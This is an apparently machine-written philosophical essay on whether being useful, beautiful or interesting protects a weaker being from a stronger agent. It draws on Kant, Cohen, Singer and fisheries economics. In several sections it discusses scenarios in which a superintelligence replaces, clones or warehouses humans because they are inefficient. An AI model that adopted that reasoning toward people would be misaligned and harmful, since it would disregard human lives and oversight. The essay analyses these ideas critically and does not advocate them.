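# Does being useful, beautiful or interesting to a more capable agent protect a weaker one?

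## The question and the terms it needs

People keep many living things they could do without, usually because they find them useful, beautiful or interesting. The question is whether such reasons protect a weak party from a strong one over the long run. It comes up in the history of farm animals, rare species, and minorities who depended on a ruler's favor, and lately in debates about artificial intelligence. Some researchers and company founders expect superintelligence, meaning machines that far exceed humans at almost everything. One reason people give for not fearing such machines is that humans would be worth having around.

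A woman owns a hill farm with an orchard too steep for a cart. She keeps a donkey, which carries the apples down every autumn and eats the grass of two good acres all year round. She is also fond of it and likes to see it at the gate in the morning. A being's upkeep cost is the land, energy and matter that keep it alive, measured by what else they could produce. The donkey's two acres could feed several sheep, so its upkeep cost is the wool and lambs she goes without. The donkey stays as long as its carrying and her fondness for it together outweigh the wool and lambs. But she might buy a small tracked carrier that brings the apples down in a third of the time, or over ten years she might stop noticing the donkey at the gate. Either change would leave the donkey in a much worse position, even if it ate and did the same as before.

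The farmer here is the more capable agent, meaning the party that controls the resources a weaker being needs and can decide whether it lives. Protection means a lasting reason for that agent not to destroy or displace the weaker being. Most of the difficulty is in establishing whether the reason lasts. Nobody doubts that a donkey is fairly safe in the week before the apple harvest. People disagree about whether the reason remains once the agent stops needing or liking the weaker being, and whether it holds when something better becomes available.

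### Four ways of being worth something

Philosophers distinguish kinds of value by asking why a thing is good and then asking the same about the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives this example. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it pleases them. If someone then asks why their pleasure is good, the only answer left may be that it just is. The earlier things in the chain get their value from the last one.

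A thing has instrumental value, as a corkscrew does, if it is worth something as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a chain of means runs from A to Z and only Z is good for its own sake, no value is lost when somebody finds a shorter route that skips a few letters. Similarly, if a farmer uses a donkey to bring apples down a hill, her wish for the apples gives her a reason to feed the donkey only as long as it carries them. This weakness of usefulness is called replaceability, which means that the valuer can exchange one thing without loss for another that serves as well or better.

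Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, regardless of what it brings about. Most people value a friend this way. They would want her to be well even if she moved abroad and they never heard from her again.

Even if a more capable agent recognises that a weaker one has final value, meaning value for its own sake, that may not protect the weaker one permanently. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test in which one imagines a thing existing entirely alone and asks whether its existence would be good. The test suits things whose worth lies in their own make-up. But Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) argue in *A Distinction in Value* that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things. The usual examples are a rare stamp and the pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Both would fail Moore's test, because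 a stamp existing alone would not be rare in any interesting sense and the pen would have signed nothing.

Some philosophers resist this and hold that all final value depends on a thing's own make-up. But if Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen are right, a thing can lose its final value without changing itself, because its relations to other things have changed. A rare stamp would lose its final value if a crate of the same stamps turned up in somebody's attic. Christine Korsgaard, who drew the distinction between final and intrinsic value in 1983, goes further and allows that people value luxurious instruments, such as a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, for their own sakes on condition that they are useful. The farmer might likewise sincerely care about her donkey for its own sake, but stop caring when it can no longer work.

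Aesthetic value is the value a thing has because perceiving or contemplating it is rewarding. A cherry tree in flower has it for a passer-by who does not own the tree and will never eat from it. Aesthetic hedonism holds that things have aesthetic value because they give pleasure when people experience them. This comes close to making aesthetic value a kind of usefulness, with the tree as a means to pleasure. Van der Berg, in *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics*, describes hedonism as the dominant view and reviews six lines of argument against it.

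A long-standing worry about hedonism is that if only the pleasure counts, a drug that produced the same experience would supply the same value, and the owner could cut the tree down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic*, hedonists usually reply that nobody can have the experience without the object, because it would not be the same experience if it were not an experience of that tree. Their recent opponents think the tree pleases people because it is beautiful, not the reverse, so the pleasure is how people register a value that was already there.

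Even without settling that dispute, we have good reason to distinguish beauty from usefulness. A thing can borrow value from something else without being a means to it. A good medical test result, for example, is welcome because it indicates health, though it does not cause it. The twentieth-century American philosopher C. I. Lewis used the term "inherent value" for the value a painting has because of the appreciation it makes possible, even if nobody ever looks at it. Beauty and usefulness also differ in practice. A better corkscrew takes over the whole job of the old one, but a finer cherry tree next door leaves the first tree as pretty as it was. Beauty is therefore less exposed to rivals than usefulness is, at least while there is room for both trees and someone still looks at them.

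Novelty value is the value a thing has because something new can still be learned from it. A detective novel has a lot of it on a first reading and very little once the reader knows who did it, though the book may keep other merits, such as good prose. The philosopher William Frankena included "adventure and novelty" in his long list of things that are good in themselves, along with beauty and aesthetic experience. This gives little support to the interesting thing itself, because Frankena counts the encounter with something new as good, and a reader who values such encounters has good reason to move on to another book after finishing one.

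All four definitions concern the value a thing has, but its survival depends on what the more capable agent cares about and does. The donkey's life might have great final value, which would give the donkey a claim on the farmer, but this wouldn't protect it if she didn't recognize that value. So a proof that humans or pandas matter for their own sakes would not by itself show that a stronger agent will spare them. We would also need some reason to think that the agent will recognize their value and act on it.

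### What protection can cover

The word "protect" is also ambiguous. An agent can protect a kind of being, the individuals now alive, or a life that is good for them, and it can do any of these while failing at another.

Suppose a man owns an island with two hundred sheep of a breed found nowhere else, and he prizes them. He could truthfully say that he protects his sheep under any of three policies. He might slaughter each animal once it has bred twice. The breed could last for centuries, but no sheep would grow old. He might sterilise the whole flock and leave it on the hill with good shelter and a vet. Every sheep would have a long and pleasant life, but the breed would end with them. Or he might move the flock into narrow indoor stalls, breed from it, and treat every illness. The breed would survive and each animal would live as long as a sheep can, but in conditions that no sheep would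 choose.

Which of these a being gets depends partly on why the agent values it. A man who wants wool needs sheep, but seldom any particular sheep. Some philosophers find final value in certain animal species, and a person who held only that view would have a reason to save the species but no reason to care, for its own sake, how any one animal fares. Anyone who hopes that a stronger party will "keep humanity around" ought to say which of the three they are hoping for, because the phrase could also describe keeping a few hundred people in an enclosure.

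### Butler's letter of 1863

Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, published as "Cellarius" in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 1863, contains an early version of the hope, applied to machines. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals. He argues that human use does for machines what natural selection does for living things, since people keep and improve the machines that serve them. He concludes that people are building their own successors and will in time become the inferior race.

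Butler then gives a fairly cheerful account of what would become of people. Man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He would go on existing, even improve, and probably be better off under the machines than in his present wild state. Butler argues first that people on the whole treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep with great kindness, so machines can be expected to treat people the same way. He also argues that machines need people to feed and repair them, to build new ones, and to reuse the dead ones in making them. He asks the reader to imagine that every animal in Great Britain except man died when all foreign trade had stopped. The loss of human life would be terrible, and machines without mankind would be as badly off or worse, so they would harm themselves by destroying it.

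The dependence argument is the stronger of the two, but it supports less than Butler concludes from it. Dependence gives the machines a reason to keep people in working order, but not necessarily to be kind to them. In Butler's own example, people depend on sheep and eat them. He answers that machines cannot eat people, and also claims that meat-eating has added far more to the happiness of the lower animals than it has taken away. That might conceivably be true of sheep in total, since farmers breed so many that would not otherwise exist, but it does not protect any particular sheep. Butler moves from how a species fares as a whole to how its individual members fare without acknowledging the difference.

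He writes that machines will depend on people entirely until they develop reproductive organs of their own, which puts a time limit on the protection this dependence gives people. He thought this was remote and joked about courtship between steam engines. But he also noticed that machines were already helping to make machines, and that people had an interest in taking this further, so the people protected by the dependence are also working to end it. Elsewhere in the letter, while discussing size, he remarks that watches may one day replace clocks, which will then become extinct like the early saurians. He doesn't connect this with the human case, but it fits fairly well, because clocks survived through their usefulness to people and could lose that protection if something more convenient replaced them.

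Butler's letter makes the hopeful argument but ends by calling for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. If that is impossible, he adds, people are already enslaved. He reused the passage about kindness almost word for word in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), but there it is the opinion of people whom the writer thinks too ready to accept a dishonourable future. They concede that the machines will rule "with a rod of iron".

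### Two positions and five kinds of evidence

Present-day writers disagree about what happens once the dependence Butler described ends. Some think a more capable agent will keep weaker beings because they remain useful, beautiful or interesting to it. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber have each defended a version of this view that relies on interest. Others think such value lasts only until something else serves the purpose better. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

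No one has observed a superintelligence deciding what to do with a weaker species, so all the evidence is indirect. Philosophical argument can establish what an agent would lose by replacing one valued thing with another, and whether doing so would be consistent with its values. It cannot establish which values a given agent will have. In formal models, mostly from economics and learning theory, the modeller fixes an agent's goals and works out the costs and prices at which the agent keeps a being alive. The conclusions are exact, but their reliability depends on whether the assumed goals and prices are right.

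The human treatment of other species is the closest we have to a real test. Humans had overwhelming power, the stakes for the animals were life and death, and in many cases a species stopped being useful or fashionable, so historians can see what happened next. But this record covers only one kind of powerful agent. Humans are animals themselves, with an animal's sympathies, and for most of history they could not build a substitute for a horse or a songbird.

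Unlike a single history, a statistical study of human groups lets researchers compare many towns or states and see whether groups fared better where rulers needed their skills or labour. The gap in power is much smaller here, though. A persecuted minority can sometimes flee, bargain or fight, and its rulers belong to the same species and may share its language. Experiments on people and on language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) allow tighter control, since the experimenter can change only how useful or attractive a creature seems and record whom the subject chooses to save. But the choice is usually hypothetical, so the subject doesn't have to give up anything, such as pasture, to keep the animal alive.

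## Philosophical arguments about whether valued things can be replaced

If a hill farmer wants her donkey only for carrying apples, she loses nothing when she replaces it with a tracked carrier. Philosophers have asked whether there is anything we value that can't be replaced this way without loss. Their answers depend on what exactly a person values when she values a thing.

### Price and dignity

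In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant divides whatever has worth into things with a price, which an equivalent can replace, and things with a dignity, which are above all price and have no equivalent.

Kant says that useful things, such as skill and industry in labor, have a "market price" because they meet common human needs. Things that please our taste without meeting a need, such as wit, lively imagination and moods, have an "affective price". So for Kant charm can be replaced, just as usefulness can, and one witty dinner guest could replace another. He doesn't discuss novelty in this passage, but he would probably have said the same of an interesting guest.

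Kant holds that only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity. By humanity he means rational nature, the capacity to set ends for oneself, which a being of another species could also have. He grounds its dignity in autonomy, meaning that a rational being obeys only laws that it could also lay down for everyone. From this he derives the command to treat humanity in any person always as an end and never merely as a means. An employer may use a carpenter's skill but may not treat the carpenter as nothing more than that skill. A machine that saws better may therefore lower the carpenter's wage, but it doesn't make him disposable.

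Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that dignity is better understood as a status than as a value. If dignity were an enormous price, say a million of something, an agent who could get a million and one by destroying a person would have a reason to do it. Kant says that nobody can bring dignity into a computation with price at all.

This would be strong but narrow protection. It covers only individuals capable of morality, so it would not protect a donkey or a panda. It also does not guarantee a good life. Kant grants that humanity could subsist if nobody contributed to anyone else's happiness, and he treats helping others as a further, looser duty. The protection does not depend on being useful, beautiful or interesting either. In Kant's terms, people who hope that a stronger party will spare them for those qualities are hoping to have a high price.

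### Valued for its own sake, on conditions

Kant gives no argument in that passage for the claim that everything pleasing has an equivalent, and people don't always behave as if this were true. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers had confused final value, the value of something valued for its own sake, with the value a thing has in itself. In Korsgaard's view, people can value a cherry tree for its own sake even though it would have no value if nobody took an interest in it. Anyone who confuses the two kinds of value will wrongly conclude that if the tree is good only because people enjoy it, it must be a mere means to enjoyment.

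Korsgaard's best-known example, which Tucker quotes at length in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, is a mink coat. People who want mink coats won't accept plastic parkas instead, even if the parkas keep the cold out better. They may list the coat among the things they have always wanted, next to travel and peace of mind. Yet nobody would think about coats if humans didn't get cold, and the wish for mink depends on a good deal of economics and symbolism. Aesthetic value could likewise be final value, and so more than usefulness, while still depending on there being somebody who cares.

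Tucker replies that the coat can't have final value, and thinks it has sentimental value instead. Korsgaard says its value depends partly on its usefulness against the cold. But a thing is useful only because something else, such as being warm, is good. So the coat's value comes from the value of something else, and final value isn't supposed to come from there. One could answer that only part of the coat's value does, but Tucker points out that the same is true of knives, since a knife's usefulness depends partly on its own shape, and nobody wants to say that knives have final value.

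I doubt that the coat's owner would notice the difference. On either description, she turns down the parka but would stop doing so if the conditions behind her wish for mink disappeared. Korsgaard has since moved towards making value depend on someone. Tucker notes that she later denied that anything has final value unconditionally, and her *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025) defends the view that whatever is good must be good for someone.

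An agent can value something about a being, even for its own sake, and have no reason to keep the being alive. People valued mink fur for its own sake, for example, and killed minks to get it.

### Valuing the tree and valuing the blossom

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) describes and defends a bias towards keeping a valuable thing even when one could replace it with something more valuable. G. A. Cohen calls this attitude conservatism, with a small c. He distinguishes valuing something as the particular valuable thing it is from valuing it merely for the value that resides in it. A woman who refuses to exchange her mink coat for a parka might still accept a finer mink. To refuse that too, she would have to care about her particular coat. Cohen also describes valuing a thing because of its special relation to oneself, as a father may value his daughter's clumsy drawing of a horse.

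Suppose two neighbors, Anna and Joseph, each have an old pear tree outside the window and love its blossom. A nursery offers to replace each tree for free with a full-grown one whose blossom is thicker and lasts a week longer. Anna agrees that the new tree is lovelier and accepts. She valued the beauty outside her window and now has more of it, so her choice is neither shallow nor inconsistent. Joseph also agrees that the new tree is lovelier, but he refuses because he wants his own tree to keep standing there.

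If the nursery offered a tree exactly as beautiful as the old one, Anna would be indifferent, and a five-pound voucher would be enough to make her swap. Joseph would still refuse. But if his tree began to lean over the children's bedroom, he would probably have it felled, because other reasons can outweigh his bias towards keeping it. He may well have come to love the tree for its blossom, but he no longer judges by blossom when somebody offers him more of it. So beauty can protect a thing indirectly, by causing an attachment that lasts even when something more beautiful is on offer.

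Yudkowsky and Soares claim that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. This is a good argument about an agent like Anna, but it is much weaker when applied to an agent like Joseph, who isn't looking for a solution.

Philosophers disagree about where Joseph's reason comes from. According to *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021), people who think we should always bring about the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as valuable for its own sake. The old tree has a history that the new one lacks, so the exchange loses something. I don't think this explains Joseph's reason well, because if history were just one more quality to add up, he ought to give up his tree for one that Isaac Newton sat under. The article also considers a view closer to Cohen's, that we have stronger reason to preserve some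 sources of value than to promote them.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues from psychology instead. People become attached to valuable things that are part of their lives, including fairly ordinary ones. Breaking an attachment hurts, which is a reason to favor a thing somebody is attached to over a thing nobody is attached to. A weaker being therefore wouldn't have to be remarkable to benefit, but would only have to become part of the stronger agent's life. However, this reason depends on the pain of parting, so it doesn't apply to an agent that feels no such pain.

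### Species as objects of beauty

An agent can be attached to a kind of living thing, to one animal, or to neither. In "Why Do Species Matter?" (1981), Lilly-Marlene Russow tests the usual reasons for saving species against awkward cases. People wanted to save Père David's deer even though it had lost any role in a wild ecosystem, so ecological role may not be what they care about. They don't seem to value mere diversity either, since few would think one more kind of laboratory rat improved the world. Russow concludes that species don't matter in themselves. She argues that people value the beauty of individual animals, and that they value members of a rare species more highly because they have fewer chances to see one.

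Russow's view implies that a species loses part of its claim to protection as it recovers, much as a rare stamp loses value when many more copies are found. It also gives an owner no reason not to replace one beautiful bird with another, unless he has become attached to the first.

*Appreciating the Forest from the Trees* (Blog of the APA, 2023) agrees with Russow that individual organisms can have high aesthetic value but disputes part of her account. A companion essay, *Nature's Beauty Is Historical* (Blog of the APA, 2023), gives one reason a whole species might have aesthetic value that a lookalike would lack. The botanists John Bartram and his son William found the Franklin tree in 1765, and William later returned for seeds and planted them in his garden. The tree had vanished from the wild by the early nineteenth century, and as far as anyone knows, every Franklin tree alive today descends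 from those seeds. If that history is part of the tree's beauty, a nursery can't breed a substitute. The species survived because somebody liked it enough to collect seeds, though it survived in gardens and arboreta rather than in the wild.

In "Philosophical Problems for Environmentalism" (1986), Elliott Sober asks why anyone should save a species beyond its known usefulness. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 43 Summary*, he criticizes the appeal to uses that people may yet discover, the claim that each extinction sets us on course for disaster, and the habit of ranking the wild above the domesticated. He then turns to aesthetic value, proposing that we think of natural objects roughly as we think of works of art. We can value a painting for more than the pleasure and use we get from it without supposing that it has interests of its own. Environmentalists could therefore keep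 their ordinary ethics and still have a reason to save a species.

Attfield (2011), in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance*, objects that Sober was wrong to treat the appeal to undiscovered uses as an argument from ignorance, because it is an argument from probability. He also has doubts about Sober's use of aesthetic value to avoid theories that give value to wholes such as species.

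Loftis's *Three Problems for the Aesthetic Foundations of Environmental Ethics* (2003) also raises problems for the comparison with art. Loftis argues that aesthetic value gives weak reasons for action at best, judging by how much weight we give it elsewhere. Most of us would leave a fine painting in a burning gallery to save the guard. He also points out that environmentalists want to protect many things that aren't beautiful, and he thinks attempts to change our taste so that we find them beautiful have failed. *Endangered Species and Intrinsic Value* discusses the chub, a Colorado River fish with no appreciable use or beauty. A group of specialists still works to keep it from extinction, so people sometimes protect a species for reasons other than its beauty.

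Loftis's remaining objection, that development can be as attractive as nature, is the most damaging for anyone who hopes to survive by being beautiful. If beauty is all we want, an architect is free to drain a marsh and replace it with something equally beautiful, which is the same kind of exchange the nursery offered Anna.

*Defending Aesthetic Protectionism* replies that aesthetic reasons are far from trivial if they include what people know about a place and their sense of it as a place. Hettinger (2016) points out that beauty has already shaped the law, as in England's Areas of Outstanding Natural Beauty and the American Endangered Species Act. I think this answers the charge of weakness fairly well. But it answers the architect only by bringing in knowledge of this marsh and a feeling for this place, and an agent who cared only about how things look would have neither.

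### The pig's interest in bacon

Butler's claim that meat-eating does animals more good than harm has had other defenders. Leslie Stephen, a Victorian essayist, wrote in an 1896 collection: "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." If nobody ate pork, farmers would breed no pigs. So someone who eats pork causes one pig's death but also gives farmers a reason to breed another. Critics call this argument the "logic of the larder".

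Henry Salt, an English campaigner for animals, answered within the year. *The Philosopher and the Pig* argues that nobody can show that being born benefits a pig, and that a philosopher who eats bacon therefore can't claim to have made a bargain with it. There was no pig to bargain with before it was born. *The Dilemma of the Dean* applies Stephen's reasoning to fox hunting. Hunting men let the fox breed only so that they can hunt it, so by that reasoning the fox has an interest in the hunt. The clergyman in Salt's dialogue protests that hunting is a cruel amusement while bacon is a necessity. The other speaker reminds him that his argument was about the pig's interest, not his own need for bacon.

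In *Taking Life*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2011) thinks Salt was too quick to dismiss beings who don't yet exist. He borrows a case from Derek Parfit. A woman's doctor tells her that a child she conceives now will have a significant disability, but that if she waits three months her child won't. She doesn't wait. Her child has a life worth living, and waiting would have produced a different child, so she hasn't harmed the one she has. Most people still think she did wrong. If they are right, we sometimes have to consider beings who would exist only if we chose differently, so we can't reject Stephen's argument merely because it relies on considering them.

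Singer restates Stephen's argument as a claim about replacement. If a farmer painlessly kills an animal and replaces it with one that would not otherwise have existed and whose life is equally pleasant, total happiness stays the same. Utilitarians who want the greatest total must accept this in principle. Singer compares animals, as these utilitarians treat them, to receptacles. Breaking one doesn't matter if its contents are moved to another without spilling. He warns against taking the comparison too far, because pleasure can't exist without someone to feel it.

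He also shows that the argument would justify breeding human clones with the minds of contented infants and killing them humanely for their organs. By Stephen's reasoning, nobody would have a stronger interest in the demand for organs than the clones, who would exist only because of it. The argument can't defend factory farms, where life seems to be more of a burden than a benefit to the animals.

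Singer limits replaceability by distinguishing beings that are merely conscious from beings that see themselves as existing over time. He argues that a self-aware being can want to go on living, and that satisfying a new being's wants doesn't make up for thwarting that one. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh a desire to live, newly created preferences should be able to outweigh it too. Singer answers that we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. He compares an unsatisfied preference to a debt, so creating a preference and then satisfying it produces no net gain.

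Singer admits that, because everyone dies with some wishes unfulfilled, the debt model implies it would have been better if nobody had been born. To avoid this, he adds a second kind of value, which good lives have independently of anyone's preferences, but he concedes that it isn't easy to say what to do when the two conflict. In a comment published with the chapter, Leslie Francis repeats Hart's point that a large enough credit may outweigh an outstanding debt. This would be false only if debts had absolute weight, which she finds implausible. Another commentator doubts that Singer has drawn the line in the right place, because a cow walking towards greener grass wants something in the near future, and a painless death on the way would frustrate that desire.

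Whoever is right about the ethics, demand for bacon protects pigs no better than demand for mutton protected Butler's sheep. It gives farmers a reason to kill every pig they breed, and it will no longer give them a reason to breed pigs once people get bacon from something else.

### Whether the attachment lasts

Joseph refuses the exchange without appealing to dignity, but a weaker being can't count on the stronger party being like him. Some people treat nearly everything they own as Anna does, and none of Cohen's arguments shows that this is irrational. Joseph's attachment to his pear tree doesn't protect the moles under his lawn, and if he becomes attached to the lawn too, they are worse off than they would be next door. Quigley's account suggests that a stronger party would grow attached to whatever it lived among, which might include the weaker beings but might equally include things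 that compete with them for land.

Attachments can also end because a person stops caring about things, even when nothing better has been offered. Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007) tells the story of Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who wrote to Kant in 1791 after a love affair had failed. She told him that she had found nothing that could replace the man she had lost, and that everything else was trinkets by comparison. This is a strong form of Cohen's attitude. In a second letter she reported that nothing attracted her any more and that she had given up the sciences and the arts.

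Attachment does have an advantage when the agent can choose its own future tastes. Suppose someone offers Joseph a pill that would make him indifferent to his tree. He has a reason to refuse, because he can foresee what will happen to the tree once he stops caring about it. Anna has no such reason to refuse a pill that would make her enjoy paper blossom as much as real blossom. So an agent that could edit its own preferences might keep its attachments and drop the pleasures that take more resources to satisfy. But this applies only to changes that the agent foresees and can prevent, and Maria did not choose the change in her preferences.

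An agent with entirely benevolent final values could still replace us. An agent that values something for its own sake isn't waiting for a better means, but whether this protects us depends on what it values in this way. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) separates the question of whether a thing has final value from the question of whether we are ultimately concerned for that thing or only for some larger whole to which it adds value. Someone who wants the world to contain as much happiness as possible values each person's happiness for its own sake, but is ultimately concerned with the total. Singer notes that if it is good to fill the planet with happy beings, we should eliminate almost all humans to make room for a much larger number of small happy animals.

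Kant would object that a person's dignity doesn't depend on anyone's attachment to him. In his view, the moral law binds every rational being, so a more capable agent would have a reason to spare rational beings whether or not it liked them. If he is right, this is the only protection discussed here that doesn't depend on the agent's tastes. But at this stage of the *Groundwork* Kant says he has not yet proved that any unconditional commands exist, and many philosophers still think nobody has. He also never supposes that everyone bound by the law obeys it, and one of his main examples is a man considering a promise he won't keep. Kant says that duty doesn't apply to the head of the moral realm, but only a being with no needs and no limits on its powers can hold that place. An agent that was merely much stronger than we are, and had its own plans for the land, would still be bound by the law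 and, like the man in the example, might break it.

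## Economic models of when a useful being is kept

A strong agent that feels no duty or attachment to a weaker being may still keep it because it is useful. Economists have to assume what the agent wants, but they can then work out how useful the being must be to stay alive, and how that threshold changes as the agent gets richer, more patient or better equipped.

### Symmetry, eggs and beef

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares defend their claim about efficiency with the example of a superintelligence that cares about symmetry. Somebody might expect it to spare people because human bodies are roughly symmetrical and human factories make many car wheels. Yudkowsky and Soares chose symmetry instead of truth or beauty because those sound nice, and people are tempted to think that a machine devoted to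 them would be nice too.

They answer that a superintelligence could rearrange the atoms of a human body into something more symmetrical, and could make symmetrical objects more efficiently than people do, so humans would go extinct. Even if its notion of symmetry were so odd that only humans satisfied it, it could replace the people now alive with clones of the most symmetrical ones or with newly engineered humans. Humanity would then survive without its present members. The survivors would probably have a bad life, because the superintelligence could keep more humans by storing them, which would use fewer resources than letting them walk about.

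Hens are in no danger of dying out, because people have no more efficient way to get eggs. But farmers have bred them to lay faster, and have kept them in very unpleasant conditions because that was the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Some chickens now grow breasts so large that they can't walk. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the pressure to treat hens better comes from people who care about hens, and that a wish for cheap eggs would never produce it. They expect cows to become much rarer if people learn to make beef and milk without them, because few people would keep a cow for fun.

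The argument is most convincing on living conditions, because hens have already gone through what it describes. Its claim that something will always do a human's job better is less certain, because it is a prediction about technology. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies supports the prediction with chess, where a human and an AI working together play better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone, so adding the human makes play worse even if the human works for free. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the suggestion that a superintelligence would want varied advice by saying that it could design AI minds far more varied than human ones and run them on less energy. But an agent may want several things, and want each of them less as it gets more of it, so it could still have a use for a supplier that isn't the best.

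### Dividing resources between two wants

Suppose an agent has 100 units of land and energy. Each unit it devotes to weaker beings gives it 1 unit of what it wants, and each unit it devotes to the best alternative gives it 3. If returns are linear, the hundredth unit yields as much as the first. The agent then gets 300 by devoting everything to the alternative and loses 2 for every unit it moves to the weaker beings, so it gives them nothing. It would make the same choice if the alternative gave 1.01 instead of 3, because with linear returns it does best by putting everything into the better option, however small the advantage.

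Few human wants are like this. A second pear tree outside the window usually adds less than the first did. Economists call what one more unit adds to what is already there its marginal value, and a simple way to make marginal value fall is to use square roots. Let R be the agent's total resources and x the part it spends on the weaker beings. Let a measure how strongly it wants what they provide, and b how strongly it wants what the alternative provides. The agent then chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

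a√x + b√(R − x)

It does best when the last unit spent on each side adds the same amount, so that a/(2√x) equals b/(2√(R − x)). Solving for x gives

x = R · a² / (a² + b²)

With R = 100, a = 1 and b = 3, the weaker beings get 10 units, whereas they got nothing under linear returns. With b = 30, they get about 0.11 units.

Suppose the weaker beings need 5 units to stay alive, so 0.11 is too little, and are worthless to the agent unless they live. The agent then has to choose between giving them at least 5 units and giving them none. Giving them 5 would add √5, or about 2.2, to the agent's total and take away 30(√100 − √95), or about 7.6, so it lets them die. If the agent had 10,000 units, giving them 5 would take away only about 0.75, so it would keep them alive and give them about 11. The agent starts keeping them when it has roughly 1,130 units. In this model, a rich agent can keep beings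 alive that a poor one would let die, even though it values them no more.

However, agents often get richer by finding better ways to use what they have, which also tends to raise b. If R rises a hundredfold to 10,000 while b rises tenfold to 300, the weaker beings get 0.11 units again.

The square roots also imply that what the weaker beings provide satisfies a separate want, with its own falling marginal value. This assumption matters more than the numbers. Suppose the agent wants eggs, and wants each further egg less than the one before. It will still get all of them from whichever source yields the most per unit of resources: √(x + 3(R − x)) is largest when x is zero, even though the marginal value of eggs falls. So falling marginal value doesn't guarantee that the agent will spare us. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds wherever people supply more of something the agent can get elsewhere,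 and it fails only if the agent wants something only people can supply.

### When it pays to kill the last whale

In the allocation model, the agent divides its resources once. But living things reproduce, so an owner who leaves them alone this year will have more next year. In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973), the mathematician Colin Clark asked whether a single profit-maximizing owner would always leave enough animals to breed.

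Economists of the time mostly blamed overfishing on the lack of an owner, since nobody has a reason to spare a fish that the next boat will catch. A 1962 study of Pacific halibut by Crutchfield and Zellner had concluded that a private owner would never push a stock below the level that gives the largest lasting catch. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, describe how Clark showed that such an owner might rationally take the stock to the brink of extinction. Munro had worked with Clark on a simpler version of the theory, published in 1975, which starts from this equation:

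dx/dt = F(x) − h, where F(x) = rx(1 − x/G)

Here x is the size of the population, h is the rate at which the owner harvests it, and F(x) is its natural growth. A small population grows at the yearly rate r, and growth falls to zero as the population approaches G, the largest number its surroundings can support.

The owner has a discount rate, written δ, which is the yearly rate at which a decision-maker counts later benefits for less than present ones. An owner with a discount rate of 5% is indifferent between $100 now and $105 in a year. If π is the profit at a given moment, the owner makes the most money over time by keeping the population at the size where

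F′(x) + (∂π/∂x)/(∂π/∂h) = δ

This means the owner should leave animals alive as long as the last one spared earns at least as much as money does elsewhere. The first term on the left is what that animal adds to the yearly growth of the stock. The second is what it saves in catching costs, because animals are cheaper to catch when there are more of them.

Some species are as easy to catch when they are scarce as when they are common. Small fish that swim in dense schools come close to this. The second term then disappears, and the best population size is

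x = (G/2)(1 − δ/r)

As the discount rate rises towards r, this falls to zero. An owner whose discount rate is above r does best to kill every animal, provided that the last ones still sell for more than they cost to catch. Munro and Sumaila note that Clark set a stricter condition, a discount rate above 2r. The extra margin allows for costs that rise as the animals get scarcer. An owner who kills them all may then make an average profit per animal as low as half the profit on the first.

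The blue whale became the standard illustration because it breeds so slowly. In *Economics of Environment*, John Lienhard asks his radio listeners to suppose that a whaling company had killed every blue whale in 1960. He says the company would by now be making more from interest on its profits than it would from whaling.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the sea can support 100,000 whales, 50,000 are alive, a small population grows by 4% a year, and each whale brings a profit of $10,000 however few are left. The stock grows by 1,000 whales a year, so the owner can take that many indefinitely and earn $10 million a year. Killing all 50,000 at once would bring in $500 million, which would earn $25 million a year at 5% interest. At 2% it would earn $10 million a year, the same as the yearly catch. At that rate, though, the owner would do better than under either plan by following the formula,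 which means killing 25,000 whales now and then taking 750 a year from the remaining 25,000. At 3% the best plan keeps 12,500 whales, and at 4% it keeps none.

These numbers assume that somebody will buy 50,000 whales at the usual price. Lienhard mentions Harold Hotelling's mine owner, who would ruin the price by digging up all the ore at once. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1979) finds that when an owner's benefit isn't simply proportional to the catch, extinction still pays if the interest rate is above the species' growth potential, but only if the initial stock is small. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) adds that some species can't recover once their numbers fall below a certain minimum. For these, extinction is the most profitable course at any discount rate if the initial stock is small enough,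 so somebody who wants the meat can gain more by killing a rare animal than by keeping it alive.

The last animals are also often expensive to find. If the cost of catching each one rises without limit as they get scarcer, hunting down the last few won't be profitable. Grafton and colleagues claimed in 2007 that real fisheries are like this, and that high discount rates therefore don't threaten any species with extinction. Clark and his colleagues disputed this. Suppose the catch is proportional to E^α x^β, where E is fishing effort and x is the size of the fish stock. Clark showed that if α + β is more than 1, extinction isn't profitable at any discount rate, and that if it is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates will make extinction profitable. Munro and Sumaila report that, for the one fishery Grafton and colleagues defended in detail, Grafton and colleagues'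 own estimates of α and β added up to exactly 1.

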